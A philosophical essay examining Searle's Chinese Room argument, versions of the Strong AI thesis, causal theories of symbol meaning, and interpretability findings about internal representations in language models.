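|---|---|---|---|
| A working computer with the right program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The man running that program, with his books and paper | Yes | Yes, for the system or a virtual mind | No if he is unreliable; unsettled if he never tires or slips |
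| A lookup table with the same answers | Yes | No, unless every program with the right answers counts as the right program | No |
| A chance sequence of the right states | Yes, while it lasts | Yes in the loose form, no in the strict form | No |

The lookup table and the man fail for different reasons. The lookup table is a different program from one that works out its replies, so even a believer in the extreme thesis can reject it as the wrong program. The man runs the right program, so a critic who wants to exclude him has to object to the mechanism running it. He is also the only one of these four systems on which the qualified thesis and the strict form of the extreme thesis might differ. The qualified thesis therefore avoids Searle's argument only if its defenders can explain why the man is the wrong kind of mechanism.

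### Other ways to divide the thesis

Sloman divided Strong AI by how a process comes about, and Hauser by what its supporters claim about thinking. Hauser used "AI proper" for the view that computers think, or could, and "Essential AI" for the view that thinking is the right kind of computing, so that something thinks if and only if it computes in the right way. He used "cognitivism" for the methodological claim that programs explain human cognition or that psychology needs concepts from AI. He found it curious that the view Searle called "weak AI" combined cognitivism with the denial of AI proper.

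This division separates Searle's argument from Penrose's more clearly than the phrase "Strong AI" does. Searle uses the Chinese Room to argue against the claim that whatever computes in the right way thinks. Penrose argues against the converse, that whatever thinks is computing, on the grounds that conscious thinking is not algorithmic. Either argument would refute Essential AI if it succeeded, but neither depends on the other.

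The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar distinction in different terms, defining strong AI as the claim that some artificial computation is thought and computationalism as the claim that all thought is computation. Neither claim implies the other. Computationalism could be true even if no electronic computer thinks, because thought might be computation that also needs living tissue. Strong AI could be true and computationalism false if some computers think by computing but people think in another way.

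On this definition, strong AI is a much weaker claim than the thesis Searle attacked. It requires only that some computer's computation amounts to thought, even if other systems running the same program don't think. If the qualified thesis is correct, strong AI would be true as soon as someone built a machine that ran the right program in the right way. Hauser's AI proper is weaker still, because it could be true even if a computer thought only because of its chemistry. Searle's argument could therefore refute Essential AI without refuting AI proper.

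The philosopher Ron Chrisley used almost the same label as Sloman for a different idea. He started from the "English reply" of Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI. Boden pointed out in 1990 that there is some understanding in the Chinese Room, because the man has to recognise the symbols and read an English rulebook. In *Weak Strong AI*, Chrisley built on this reply to defend the claim that running a program is enough for some cases of understanding. He argued that the Chinese Room cannot refute this claim.

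Sloman weakened Strong AI by restricting which ways of running a program produce understanding. On his version, running a program in the right way could produce an understanding of a whole Chinese conversation, even if the room's way of running it does not. Chrisley instead restricted what the program enables the machine to understand. His version could be true even if no program ever produced an understanding of Chinese, as long as some program produced an understanding of something.

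Chrisley claims that whatever runs the program understands its instructions. Searle's room cannot provide a counterexample, because that would require a person who runs the program without understanding its instructions. The man in the room can run the program without understanding Chinese, but he has to understand his instructions to follow them.

Chrisley's point limits what the thought experiment can prove, but it does not show that his claim is true. The man learned English before he entered the room, so his understanding of the rulebook does not come from the program. A computer may carry out an instruction because voltages open one circuit and close another, without anything in the machine understanding it. A defender of Chrisley's claim would still need a positive reason to believe that a computer understands its instructions. Sloman thought the causal links between a computer's symbols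 and its own memory and actions provided one.

### Whether anyone held the extreme thesis

In *Another try at review of Penrose for Reason*, a draft review of Penrose's book, McCarthy (1990) described Strong AI as a notion that Searle invented "in order to be refuted". The charge is fair only if nobody in the debate accepted the extreme thesis, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Searle worded the thesis of Strong AI in several ways. His 1980 definition, that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", mentions only computers and fits the qualified thesis as well as the extreme one. He introduces the extreme thesis when he says that, as far as the Chinese is concerned, he is "simply an instantiation of the computer program", which treats one instantiation as being as good as any other. By 1990 his definition had become more general. In the version McCarthy copied into his *Notes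 for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), for a system to have mental states, it is enough to "implement the right sort of program with right inputs and outputs", and the system could be anything, including a man with a rulebook. In Scientific American (1990), Searle described Strong AI as the claim that thinking is "merely the manipulation of formal symbols", but he acknowledged that not everyone working in AI accepted such an extreme view.

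In the clearest statement Searle quoted from his opponents, one of the editors of *The Mind's I* wrote that if programmed machines ever have minds, their causal powers will come from their design and programs, not their materials. Searle thought this sentence neatly combined the three theses he ascribed to Strong AI. But the editor attributes causal powers to such machines and names their design, as well as their programs, as a source of those powers. Someone who thinks design matters can deny that a man shuffling paper has the right design. The sentence commits the editor to the view that materials don't matter, which is part of both the extreme and the qualified thesis.

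Penrose named Minsky as an exponent of Strong AI, citing a 1968 work, but left open which version of the thesis he was describing. He wrote that, on this view, enacting the right algorithm "can (or must?) evoke (or be?) conscious awareness". If enacting the algorithm can evoke awareness but need not, other conditions may have to be met, as in the qualified thesis. If it must evoke awareness, the extreme thesis follows. If enacting the algorithm is awareness, then thinking and computing are the same thing, as in Hauser's Essential AI.

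The commentators and reviewers of Penrose's book also worded Strong AI in different ways. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in *Strong AI and the problem of "second-order" algorithms*, quoted the book's description of a view that Penrose rejects, that mental activity is "simply the carrying out of some well-defined sequence of operations". This view comes close to the extreme thesis. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, in *An undefended flank*, summed up Strong AI as the claim that "the mind is a digital computer". A digital computer is a machine in which each state reliably produces the next, so his summary does not imply that every way of carrying out the steps is good enough.

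Dennett, one of the people Searle had in mind, stated the view himself in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He treated two claims as equivalent, that computers could have consciousness and that people are conscious because of a complex computation "mechanically performed by our brains". The two are equivalent only if the computation alone is enough for consciousness, since human consciousness might also depend on the tissue that performs it. But "mechanically" describes how the brain performs the computation, and the word would be hard to apply to a man who reads each rule and decides to obey it.

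A review of Penrose's book in The New York Review of Books comes closest to endorsing the extreme thesis. The reviewer admitted that perhaps only computers made of neurons can be conscious, but found this unattractive and thought it more plausible that any "computer" formally similar to a brain would be conscious. The word "any" suggests the extreme thesis, but the reviewer only called this view more plausible and did not claim that it follows from what consciousness is. Whether the view applies to the Chinese Room depends on whether a man with a rulebook could be formally similar to a brain.

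People's responses to the room are better evidence of which thesis they hold than their definitions are. Someone who holds only the qualified thesis can agree with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and say that this is because the man runs the program in the wrong way. Someone who asserts the positive half of the systems reply, that the room as a whole does understand Chinese, has accepted that a man with a rulebook can run the program well enough to produce understanding. They must therefore accept at least one of the extreme thesis's strangest consequences. Chalmers goes further, because he expects the marks on paper to have a mind of their own if the right causal organisation is enough for one.

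Sloman was therefore right that Searle's opponents did not all defend the same thesis, but some of them did defend the version of Strong AI that Searle attacked. They accepted its strict form, which requires a genuine instantiation of the program. None of the statements quoted here implies the loose form, in which a chance sequence of states would be enough. Searle did not need the loose form either, because the man in his example follows the rules on purpose.

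### Whether the qualified thesis is a retreat

Searle answers that adopting the qualified thesis means giving up Strong AI. In the abstract of his 1980 article, reproduced by the MIT Open Learning Library, he concludes that Strong AI has little to tell us about thinking because "it is not about machines but about programs". If a system understands Chinese only when it runs P in way W, then P by itself is not sufficient for understanding Chinese, which is what Searle had concluded.

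In the article itself, Searle gave a similar reply to critics who said that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes a mind requires, and that this will be artificial intelligence. He did not object to the prediction, but he complained that the critics had trivialized Strong AI by redefining it as whatever artificially produces and explains cognition. He thought the original claim was interesting because it was precise enough to test.

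As a point of logic, Searle is right that W lies outside the program, because W is a condition on how the steps come about, and therefore on the machine. If the programmers tried to include W by adding the rule "Never get bored" to the book, the man could still get bored before he reached the rule, or read it and ignore it. A rule has an effect only if something carries it out, so no rule in a program can guarantee that the program will be carried out reliably.

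However, the charge of retreat does not apply to everything Sloman said. He could exclude the lookup table as the wrong program and still hold that the right program is enough. Only his exclusion of the man requires a condition on the machine.

Defenders of the qualified thesis can also argue that they have given up very little. A computer with the right program would still literally understand Chinese, without needing neurons. The program would still explain why one computer understands Chinese when another of the same model does not. Similarly, people say that a match lit because someone struck it. The match also needed oxygen, but the oxygen was there all along, and the striking made the difference. If every ordinary computer produces its steps in the right way, W is like the oxygen, and a computer with the right program understands Chinese by virtue of its program.

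Whether this defence works depends on what W is. If W required living neurons, the program would no longer be the most interesting part of the explanation, and the qualified thesis would be close to Searle's own view. If W meant only "whatever way of running the program produces understanding", the thesis would be true by definition and would not help anyone identify which machines understand. Defenders therefore need a description of W that does not mention understanding and that many different materials could satisfy.

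Sloman's reliability condition passes that test. People also have reasons to care about reliability that have nothing to do with the Chinese Room, so he did not invent the condition just to escape Searle's argument. Its weakness is that a tireless man would satisfy it. Penrose complained that Searle's position, that brains have minds and computers simulating them do not, is tenable but unhelpful without an explanation of the difference. A defender who says that computers run the program in the right way and a tireless man does not must also explain the difference.

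Sloman moved towards a qualified version of Strong AI in 1992, when he argued that the architecture of an intelligent system matters more than any algorithm. An architecture specifies what parts a system has and how they affect one another. In some architectures, several parts work at once and can interrupt each other, as a sudden noise interrupts a train of thought. The man in Searle's room does one thing at a time, so he could only imitate such a system by attending to each part in turn. If understanding required parts that actually work at the same time, he would not meet that condition, however reliable he was.

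Like the man in the room, an ordinary computer with a single processor handles each part in turn, only much faster. A condition that excludes the man because he works on one part at a time would also exclude that computer, unless understanding depends on how long the steps take. A defender of Strong AI could accept this and say that only machines with truly parallel parts understand anything, but the thesis would then no longer cover the serial computers for which people first proposed it.

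## Whether causal connections inside a machine give its symbols meaning

A machine could run a program perfectly reliably even if the symbols it handled meant nothing to it. In the 1985 paper where he worried about the bored interpreter, Sloman argued that a computer's symbols do mean something to the computer, not only to the people who use it. He looked for this meaning in the effects symbols have inside the machine.

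Sloman started from a problem with story programs, which translated each sentence into an internal code. Storing information this way isn't enough for understanding, since a filing cabinet also holds information and understands nothing. The translation helps only if the machine understands the code. If that required translating the code into another code, the machine would have to understand the new code too, and so on without end. Sloman concluded that the machine must be able to use some symbols without translating them.

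### Addresses, instructions, counters and conditions

A computer's memory is a row of numbered locations, each of which holds a number. A location's own number is its address. Suppose location 20 holds 0, location 21 holds 3, and the machine runs this program:

1. Add 1 to the number in location 20.
2. If locations 20 and 21 hold the same number, stop.
3. Otherwise, go back to line 1.

The number in location 20 rises to 1, then 2, then 3, and the machine stops. Sloman offered a causal definition for each of the four kinds of symbol used here.

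| Symbol | Sloman's definition | How the machine satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| The address "20" | A symbol refers to an object if it makes the machine's activities involve that object | "20" makes the machine read and change location 20 |
| The instruction "add 1" | A symbol denotes an action if it makes the machine perform that action | "Add 1" makes the machine add 1 |
| The numeral in location 20 | A symbol refers to a number if the machine handles it in the ways typical of counting and adding | The numeral goes up by one on each round and so counts the rounds |
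| The condition in line 2 | A symbol means that something is the case if, in certain contexts, it causes the machine to do certain things only if that is the case | The machine stops only if the two numbers are the same |

Sloman thought the counter came close to a young child's grasp of number words, which the child at first knows only as a memorised sequence used in counting games.

These definitions give Sloman an answer to Searle's suggestion that the Chinese symbols could be read as chess moves. A visitor may read "20" as a chess move, but the machine will still change location 20, because the address's effect inside the machine does not depend on how anyone reads it.

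However, the definitions are too broad. A card-sorter is an old office machine that drops punched cards into different bins according to their holes. The holes cause the machine to drop a card into a particular bin, so by Sloman's second definition they denote an action to the card-sorter. Yet Sloman wrote that card-sorters understand nothing. He could reply that a card-sorter meets one of his conditions and a computer meets many, but then he should have said that card-sorters understand very little rather than nothing.

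The definition of reference also does not allow for mistakes. If a damaged wire makes the machine open location 21 whenever it comes to the address "20", then by the definition "20" now refers to location 21, and nothing has gone wrong. But someone who calls a fox a dog in bad light has made a mistake, and "dog" still means what it did before. A symbol can have this sort of meaning only if something distinguishes using it correctly from merely using it.

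### How a machine could tell true from false

Sloman himself found a similar difficulty. A computer's manual may say that 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", but the machine's operations fit the opposite reading equally well, provided we swap "and" with "or" and "if" with "unless". Line 2 of the program then reads "Unless locations 20 and 21 hold different numbers, stop", and the machine behaves exactly as before. This is the same ambiguity as in the rulebook for ▲ and ●, but in a working computer.

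Storing sentences does not remove the ambiguity, because a machine can store false sentences as well as true ones. Sloman suggested three things that might:

- The machine checks its stored sentences, and the true ones tend to survive the checks.
- The machine stores a sentence without any label when it accepts it, so that presence in the store takes the place of "true".
- The machine has desires, and plans based on true sentences generally satisfy them.

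Suppose a robot with a low battery has stored "The charger is in the kitchen" with the label ▲ and "The charger is in the hall" with the label ●. It plans from the sentences labelled ▲, so it goes to the kitchen and recharges. If such plans usually work, it is natural to read ▲ as "true". A critic could still read ▲ as "false" and take every sentence to mean its negation, so that the robot has labelled "The charger is not in the kitchen" as false. This changes only the notation, because on both readings the robot takes the charger to be in the kitchen. Sloman warned that the link between truth and success is not simple, since one true belief combined with several false ones can lead to disaster.

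Checking also helps with the damaged wire. If the machine compares what it found at "20" with other records and rejects it, the address has a correct use that the wire failed to produce. Meaning therefore seems to need a system in which some processes can correct others, rather than a single causal link.

### Motives

Sloman also held that a machine comes closer to human understanding if it draws inferences, finds and corrects errors in what it has stored, and extends its language when something proves hard to describe. It should also be able to use the same expression to ask a question, record a fact or set a goal. He thought AI programs could already do simple versions of most of these things. Some vision programs, for example, discarded wrong conclusions drawn from noisy images. But he thought they were still some way from forming deep new concepts.

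Sloman thought existing computers had no reason at all to care about the information they stored. People care about what they understand because they have desires and preferences. A machine would need parts that generate goals and parts that compare them, and, to be fully flexible, parts that produce new generators and new ways of comparing. If its goals had developed through years of experience, people could no longer say that it had only its programmer's desires. He wrote that a machine without its own goals might understand enough to be a "slavish servant", but that nobody should leave it in charge of children or a large company.

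Five years earlier, he and Monica Croucher had made motives central in their commentary on Searle's article. They accused both Searle and AI researchers of confusing form with function. A process may have the same form as part of human understanding without doing the same job, just as an object shaped like a screwdriver may never drive a screw. Reading a sentence may change someone's memories, plans, likes or emotions. The man in the room copies some of the formal steps but none of these effects. If he receives a message in Chinese saying that his house is on fire, he will process it correctly but won't leave.

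Sloman and Croucher agreed with Searle that causal powers matter, but they meant the powers of computational processes, not of brain cells. They conjectured that a motive is typically a symbolic representation of a state of affairs or a standard for choosing, which helps control what the system does next, including how it changes its other motives. They thought a purely formal description could specify the whole system, so Searle could imagine carrying out that description by hand too. They answered this objection with the virtual mind reply, and added that the new mind, a "passenger" in Searle's own, might even infer things about him from his behaviour.

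The fire example explains why the man's work looks unlike understanding, but it is not evidence against a larger program. The message might lead the passenger to plan to go home, while the man hands out slips of paper and feels no alarm. So the appeal to motives still depends on a second mind, though it better describes what that mind would have to contain.

The two texts also set different standards. In 1980 Sloman and Croucher held that no existing AI program understands or believes anything in the ordinary sense, because none belonged to a complete enough system. In 1985 Sloman held that even simple computers attach primitive meanings to some symbols. These views are compatible because he treated understanding as a cluster of abilities and thought it pointless to ask which combination counts as real understanding. But this makes his claim about simple computers modest. A computer that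 can refer to location 20 does not thereby know what a lobster is, and the Yale programs were supposed to understand lobsters and restaurants. Sloman connected the two only by conjecturing that richer kinds of meaning require this internal kind as a basis.

### Boden and Rapaport

Boden reached a similar position in her English reply, which begins from the man's understanding of his rulebook. In *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1990), she argued that a program is not purely formal, because it is a set of instructions for making things happen. According to the course notes *Boden's Reply*, her reason is that a program takes in information and causes events that depend on it. Boden held that these consequences give even a simple program a minimal kind of meaning, and that axiom 1 of Searle's derivation is therefore false.

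In his commentary on Searle, the psychologist William Smythe drew a distinction that can be used against Boden's comparison between the man and the computer. A program can be given to a system that already understands the language of its rules, as the man understands English, or the rules can be built into the hardware, so that each happens when its turn comes. The man interprets the instruction "add 1", whereas an adding circuit just adds. Direct execution ends Sloman's regress of translations, as he wanted. But if a circuit executes instructions directly, the man's understanding of English is a poor model for whatever meaning they have there, so Boden's case has to rest on the program's consequences rather than on the rulebook.

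William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, went further and argued that syntax can be enough for semantics. In *Machine Understanding and Data Abstraction in Searle's Chinese Room* (1985), he held that the Chinese Room shows at most that one particular program fails to produce understanding. A different program might attach meanings to the symbols, and the attaching would itself be an algorithm. His theory of "syntactic semantics", which he defended again in *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down* (2018), explains how this could be. In outline:

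1. A mind connects a word with a thing by way of its own internal representation of the thing.
2. Its representations of words and its representations of things are in the same medium, such as patterns of nerve signals.
3. The connection between them is therefore a relation among the symbols of a single system.
4. Relations among the symbols of a single system are syntax, so the semantics a mind has available to it is a kind of syntax.

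Rapaport's favourite example was Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. Her teacher spelled "water" into one hand while water ran over the other, and she realised that the signs named the water. On Rapaport's account, the spelling and the feel of the water both reached her brain as nerve signals, and she learned to connect one internal pattern with another. The philosopher Jason Ford objected that Rapaport and Searle use "syntax" and "semantics" in different senses and so talk past each other. In *Yes, She Was!* (2010), Rapaport answered that Ford had misunderstood his theory.

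Ford's complaint still has some force. Searle would accept that Keller connected two things inside her, but he would say that one of them, the feeling of cold water, was already about something. If he is right, she attached a meaningless sign to a meaningful experience, whereas the man in the room can only attach meaningless signs to one another. Rapaport needs the feeling of water to get its own meaning from further internal relations, which the example doesn't show. But the example does show that "only relations among internal symbols" may describe people as well as computers. If so, the phrase is not by itself an objection to computers.

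### Shapes, meanings and neurons

Searle answered all such proposals by arguing that the causes inside a computer only move shapes around, and that any meaning comes from the people who built or use the machine. In his reply to the 1980 commentaries, he argued that people describe a thermostat as having beliefs only because they designed it to serve their own purpose. He added that functions are always relative to an observer in this way.

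He was right that purposes can come from outside. Nothing in the physics of a stone makes it a paperweight. But Sloman's definitions mention effects, not purposes, and an address has its effects whether or not anyone has a use for them. So the disagreement is over whether such effects amount to meaning if there are enough of them and they fit together in the right way, not over what happens in the machine.

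The remark about moving shapes cannot settle this, because a similar remark is true of brains. A neuron receives chemicals from its neighbours, builds up an electrical charge and releases chemicals of its own. Someone who watched this one cell at a time would find no more meaning in it than Leibniz's visitor found in the mill. Schank made this point in his commentary, saying that what goes on in the brain is chemical reactions and electrical impulses, "just so many Chinese symbols". Sloman and Croucher added that the man at his desk can no more rule out a mind in the process than he could if someone handed him a full account of another person's neurons.

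Searle argued that because people know they mean things by their words, the activity of their neurons must be enough to produce meaning, whatever it looks like under a microscope. He even held that the internal causes matter most. When he sees a tree, the activity in his brain is enough to produce the experience of seeing a tree, and he could have exactly the same experience in a hallucination. This makes it harder for him to dismiss Sloman's proposal just because it concerns causes inside the machine. He has to say that they are the wrong kind of causes, and to support that he needs either a theory of what brains do that computers cannot, or the man's ignorance of Chinese, which is evidence only about the man.

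### Rules that nobody wrote

Schank also wrote in his commentary that the person who worked out the rules, an AI researcher, is the one who understands Chinese, rather than the man or the machine. This was a sensible answer for the programs of 1980, because someone at Yale had decided that one symbol would stand for eating and another for paying.

The answer doesn't fit today's language models. These are artificial neural networks, whose behaviour depends on the strengths of a very large number of connections. Programmers write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts these strengths so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. Nobody decides what any internal pattern will stand for, so researchers have to find out afterwards, much as McCarthy imagined a scientist matching structures in a program's memory with beliefs and goals.

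An early experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as "C5" does not show the colour of each disc, though the next legal moves depend on those colours.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on 20 million random games, written as lists of moves. The network received no rules and no picture of a board, only 60 arbitrary symbols for the 60 squares where players can move. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions. To check that it had not memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and withheld from training every game that began with it. The network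 predicted legal moves in those games almost as well.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network by training a second, smaller network, or probe, to work out the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. A probe trained on the activity of an untrained network got about 26 per cent wrong, so the first probe's accuracy did not come entirely from its own training.

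A probe can find information that a network carries but never uses, so Li and colleagues tested whether changing that information would change the network's predictions. They altered the internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network could not have met in training.

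By Sloman's fourth definition, these patterns mean something to the network, because they lead it to predict certain moves only if a disc is a certain colour. A 2023 follow-up study by Neel Nanda and two colleagues supports the view that the researchers did not supply this meaning themselves. They found that the network's code is simplest when read as "mine" and "theirs" for whoever moves next, rather than "black" and "white", the labels the first team had looked for.

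Yet the network also shows the limit of internal relations. Rotating the board 180 degrees and renaming the squares to match turns C5 into F4 and every legal game into another legal game, and a collection of random games keeps the same statistics. So nothing in the network or its training makes one of its patterns stand for C5 rather than F4. The pattern has a definite place in a structure, but people settled which square it matches when they numbered the moves. The case is more complicated than the rulebook for ▲ and ●, because it has 64 squares instead of two values, but some of the ambiguity remains.

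### Language models

Jack Lindsey and colleagues later ran similar tests on a commercial language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal pattern for Texas, which the sentence did not mention. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

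In the most extensive work so far, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal patterns that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. They mainly studied the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network reads this list and adds to its values. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the list into a score for every token that might come next.

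Write *h*ₗ for the list at some middle layer *l*, and *h*_final for the list after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The method rests on a table of numbers for each layer:

Jₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

Each entry in the table Jₗ measures how much one number in the final list changes, on average, when one number in the middle list changes slightly. The average covers many positions in 1,000 sample texts. A pattern may lead to a certain word in one text by accident, and averaging leaves the words that the pattern tends to produce in general. To read a particular *h*ₗ, the researchers multiply it by Jₗ and apply the model's usual final calculation, which produces a ranking of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table, and the part of the model's activity that it picks out the J-space.

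In an invited commentary, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues (2026) say that the J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer. It still carries the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. When the original researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7.

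When the model read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the J-space. The researchers also tried replacing it with "French". When asked about the passage, the model then gave its language as French, the local word for "hello" as "Bonjour" instead of "Hola", and the country's old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But when it simply continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

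This is much better evidence than fluent answers, because a single internal pattern contributed to answers on several subjects, and changing it changed all of them appropriately. Anthropic, the company that makes the model, gives the similar example of "France", which the model can use to retrieve a capital, a currency or a continent. Block's machine has only stored replies, so someone would have to rewrite each one separately to make it treat the passage as French. The experiments show that at least some of a language model's answers come from shared, reusable information, as a Chinese speaker's answers about hamburgers and beef do.

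When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and made many routine inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Sloman's distrust of tests based only on behaviour seems well founded, since a system can write fluently with or without this flexible use of information.

Trained language models keep count of the characters in a line of text, which helps them predict where the line will break. Nobody programmed this counter, yet it fits Sloman's definition of a symbol for a number about as well as location 20 does. Dehaene and colleagues report that the count normally stays out of the J-space and enters only when a task requires it. So a model may use a symbol for a number, in Sloman's sense, without being able to report it.

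A model's reports about itself can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that a model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other computes the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Asking a language model whether it understands is therefore a poor way to find out, whatever the reply.

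The evidence for motives is weaker. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state certain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing the patterns for these words largely undid the improvement. This resembles part of what Sloman and Croucher meant by a motive, a symbolic standard that helps to control what a system does. But they also required motives to develop through a long series of experiences, together with the system's beliefs and skills, whereas Gurnee and colleagues chose the principles and trained them into the model.

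The method's limits call for caution in drawing conclusions. The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues believe that it captures the underlying structure only approximately. However, Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of several of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

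### The same experiments on paper

Searle could accept all these results. A language model is still a program, and a tireless man with enough paper could carry out its arithmetic. If someone replaced the numbers for "Spanish" on his sheets with the numbers for "French", the room would start answering "franc" where it had answered "peseta". The man would not notice, because he would not know that any of the numbers had to do with a language, and he would understand no more Chinese than before.

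The results do affect how strongly the man's ignorance of Chinese counts as evidence. A reader of the 1980 article could imagine that the room contained only a man, some paper and a heap of arbitrary rules. If the rules are those of a trained network, the sheets also contain patterns that track what a text is about, combine with one another and guide the answers, all without the man's knowledge. Anyone who concludes from his report that nothing in the room understands Chinese is overlooking most of what happens there.

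The meaning is also harder to attribute to the programmers alone, since they did not assign "French" to any pattern and needed a new technique to find the one for it. Searle could trace the meaning to the millions of people who wrote the training text, but children also learn their words from people who already mean something by them, and we don't conclude that a child's words have only borrowed meaning. In any case, Searle's argument did not depend on where the rules came from, since he meant it to cover any program.

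None of this shows that a language model has subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't settle it. Dehaene and Naccache go further, because in their theory being conscious of something consists of having it available throughout the system in this way. They still urge caution, since the model has no body, no lasting memory of events, and almost none of the self-sustaining activity found in brains. The findings therefore leave open whether the model understands anything, for those who agree with Searle that only a conscious being can.

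When the lens returns "France", it connects an internal pattern with a word, and the reader connects that word with the country. The pattern's links to Paris, the franc and "Bonjour" show that it has the same role in the model as "France" has in a person's knowledge. With so many links, no other real country would fit, just as McCarthy's long cipher has only one sensible solution. But the relations inside the model would match a fictional country with the same capital, currency and greetings equally well.

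## Whether causal connections to the world give symbols meaning

A symbol could stand for France, and not for a fictional country with the same capital, currency and greetings, because France itself helped to produce the symbol. A machine could get this causal link from a camera pointed at France, or from text by people who have been there. The causal embedding of a machine's symbols consists of the symbols' causal relations with the machine's other parts, with its sensors and movements, and with the things the symbols are about. The man in the Chinese Room has only slips of paper to work with, and many critics think that is why nothing in the room understands Chinese.

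### The robot reply

In 1980 Searle considered a proposal from Yale, which he called the robot reply, to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The program would make the robot do something very like seeing, walking, hammering nails and eating. Supporters of the reply claimed that this robot, unlike Schank's computer, would genuinely understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the reply with causal theories of reference. On this view, the man cannot attach meanings to the Chinese characters because no sensing or movement links them to the world.

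Searle answered that anyone who makes this reply tacitly gives up Strong AI, because they add causal relations with the outside world to the manipulation of symbols. He also denied that these relations would produce understanding. If the man sat inside the robot in place of its computer, some of the Chinese symbols he received would come from the camera, and some he handed back would drive the motors in the robot's limbs, without his knowing it. The symbols from the camera would be as meaningless to him as the others. He wouldn't see what was in front of the robot or intend to move its arm.

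Supporters of the robot reply could concede that running a program is not enough for understanding without giving up much. If a robot with the right program understood Chinese, they could no longer define thinking as running a program, but they would still have a machine that thinks. Searle's case against them therefore rests mainly on his argument that a man inside the robot, following the program by hand, would still not understand Chinese.

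Searle admitted that people would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person and they knew nothing more about it. But he thought they would change their minds on learning that a man inside was manipulating symbols, or that a formal program accounted for everything the robot did. He said that people attribute minds to dogs and apes partly because they can't otherwise make sense of the animals' behaviour, and partly because the animals have eyes, noses and skin, which suggests that similar causes are at work inside. In the robot, the program takes the place of those causes. However, learning about the program gives people a reason to withdraw the attribution only if they already doubt that a program could be one of the causes of a mind.

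### A sign for hamburgers

Suppose Searle's robot works in a restaurant kitchen, and let H be the Chinese sign for "hamburger". Each time a hamburger arrives, the following happens:

1. The hamburger reflects light into the camera.
2. The camera turns the light into a grid of numbers.
3. A circuit tests the numbers and prints H on a slip of paper.
4. The man looks up H in his rulebook and hands out a slip marked K.
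5. K starts a motor, and the robot's arm puts the hamburger on a plate.

A visitor to the original room could read H as a chess move. In the kitchen, H appears when hamburgers do and makes the robot act on them, however a visitor reads it. A camera above a real board could likewise have tied the Othello network's patterns to particular squares.

The man knows none of this, so H does not mean "hamburger" to him. But H might still refer to hamburgers, just as a letter can be about hamburgers even if the postman who delivers it cannot read the language. The example leaves open whether the links are enough to make H refer to hamburgers, and whether anyone or anything in the kitchen understands H.

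### Causal theories of reference

Causal theories of mental content begin from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause mental representations of dogs (*Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

The philosopher Saul Kripke had given a related account of names in his 1970 lectures. Parents name a baby, other people learn the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of this chain can refer to the person while knowing almost nothing true about him. Many people know the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind discovered first. When they say "Peano", they still mean Peano and not Dedekind.

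Putnam argued in 1975 that words for kinds of things work in a similar way. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and a double on Twin Earth could have matched in every internal respect that matters to their thoughts about the liquid. Yet Putnam held that when each said "water", the word referred to the liquid in their own planet's rivers. If he was right, relations inside the head do not fully determine what a word refers to.

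Searle's example of the hallucinated tree showed that he gave outside causes a smaller role. He wrote that if he were a brain in a vat, he could have exactly the same mental states, although most of his beliefs would be false. He limited this claim to "at least one important sense" of content, so he and Putnam may not have been discussing the same thing. But his claim explains why he expected so little from adding a camera.

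### Fodor's commentary

In his commentary, *Searle on what only brains can do* (1980), Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program is not sufficient for intentionality, but he defended the robot reply. He thought a device could have beliefs if its symbols had the right causal links to its sensors and to things in the world. He argued that Searle's example shows only that a link running through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind.

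Causal theories of perception also have to rule out the wrong kinds of causal link. Someone sees a clock only if the clock causes their visual experience. But suppose a clock strikes, the sound wakes a hypnotist, and the hypnotist makes a blindfolded patient have a vision of that clock. The clock has caused the experience, but the patient hasn't seen it. Most people would conclude that this is the wrong kind of causal chain, not that seeing has nothing to do with causes.

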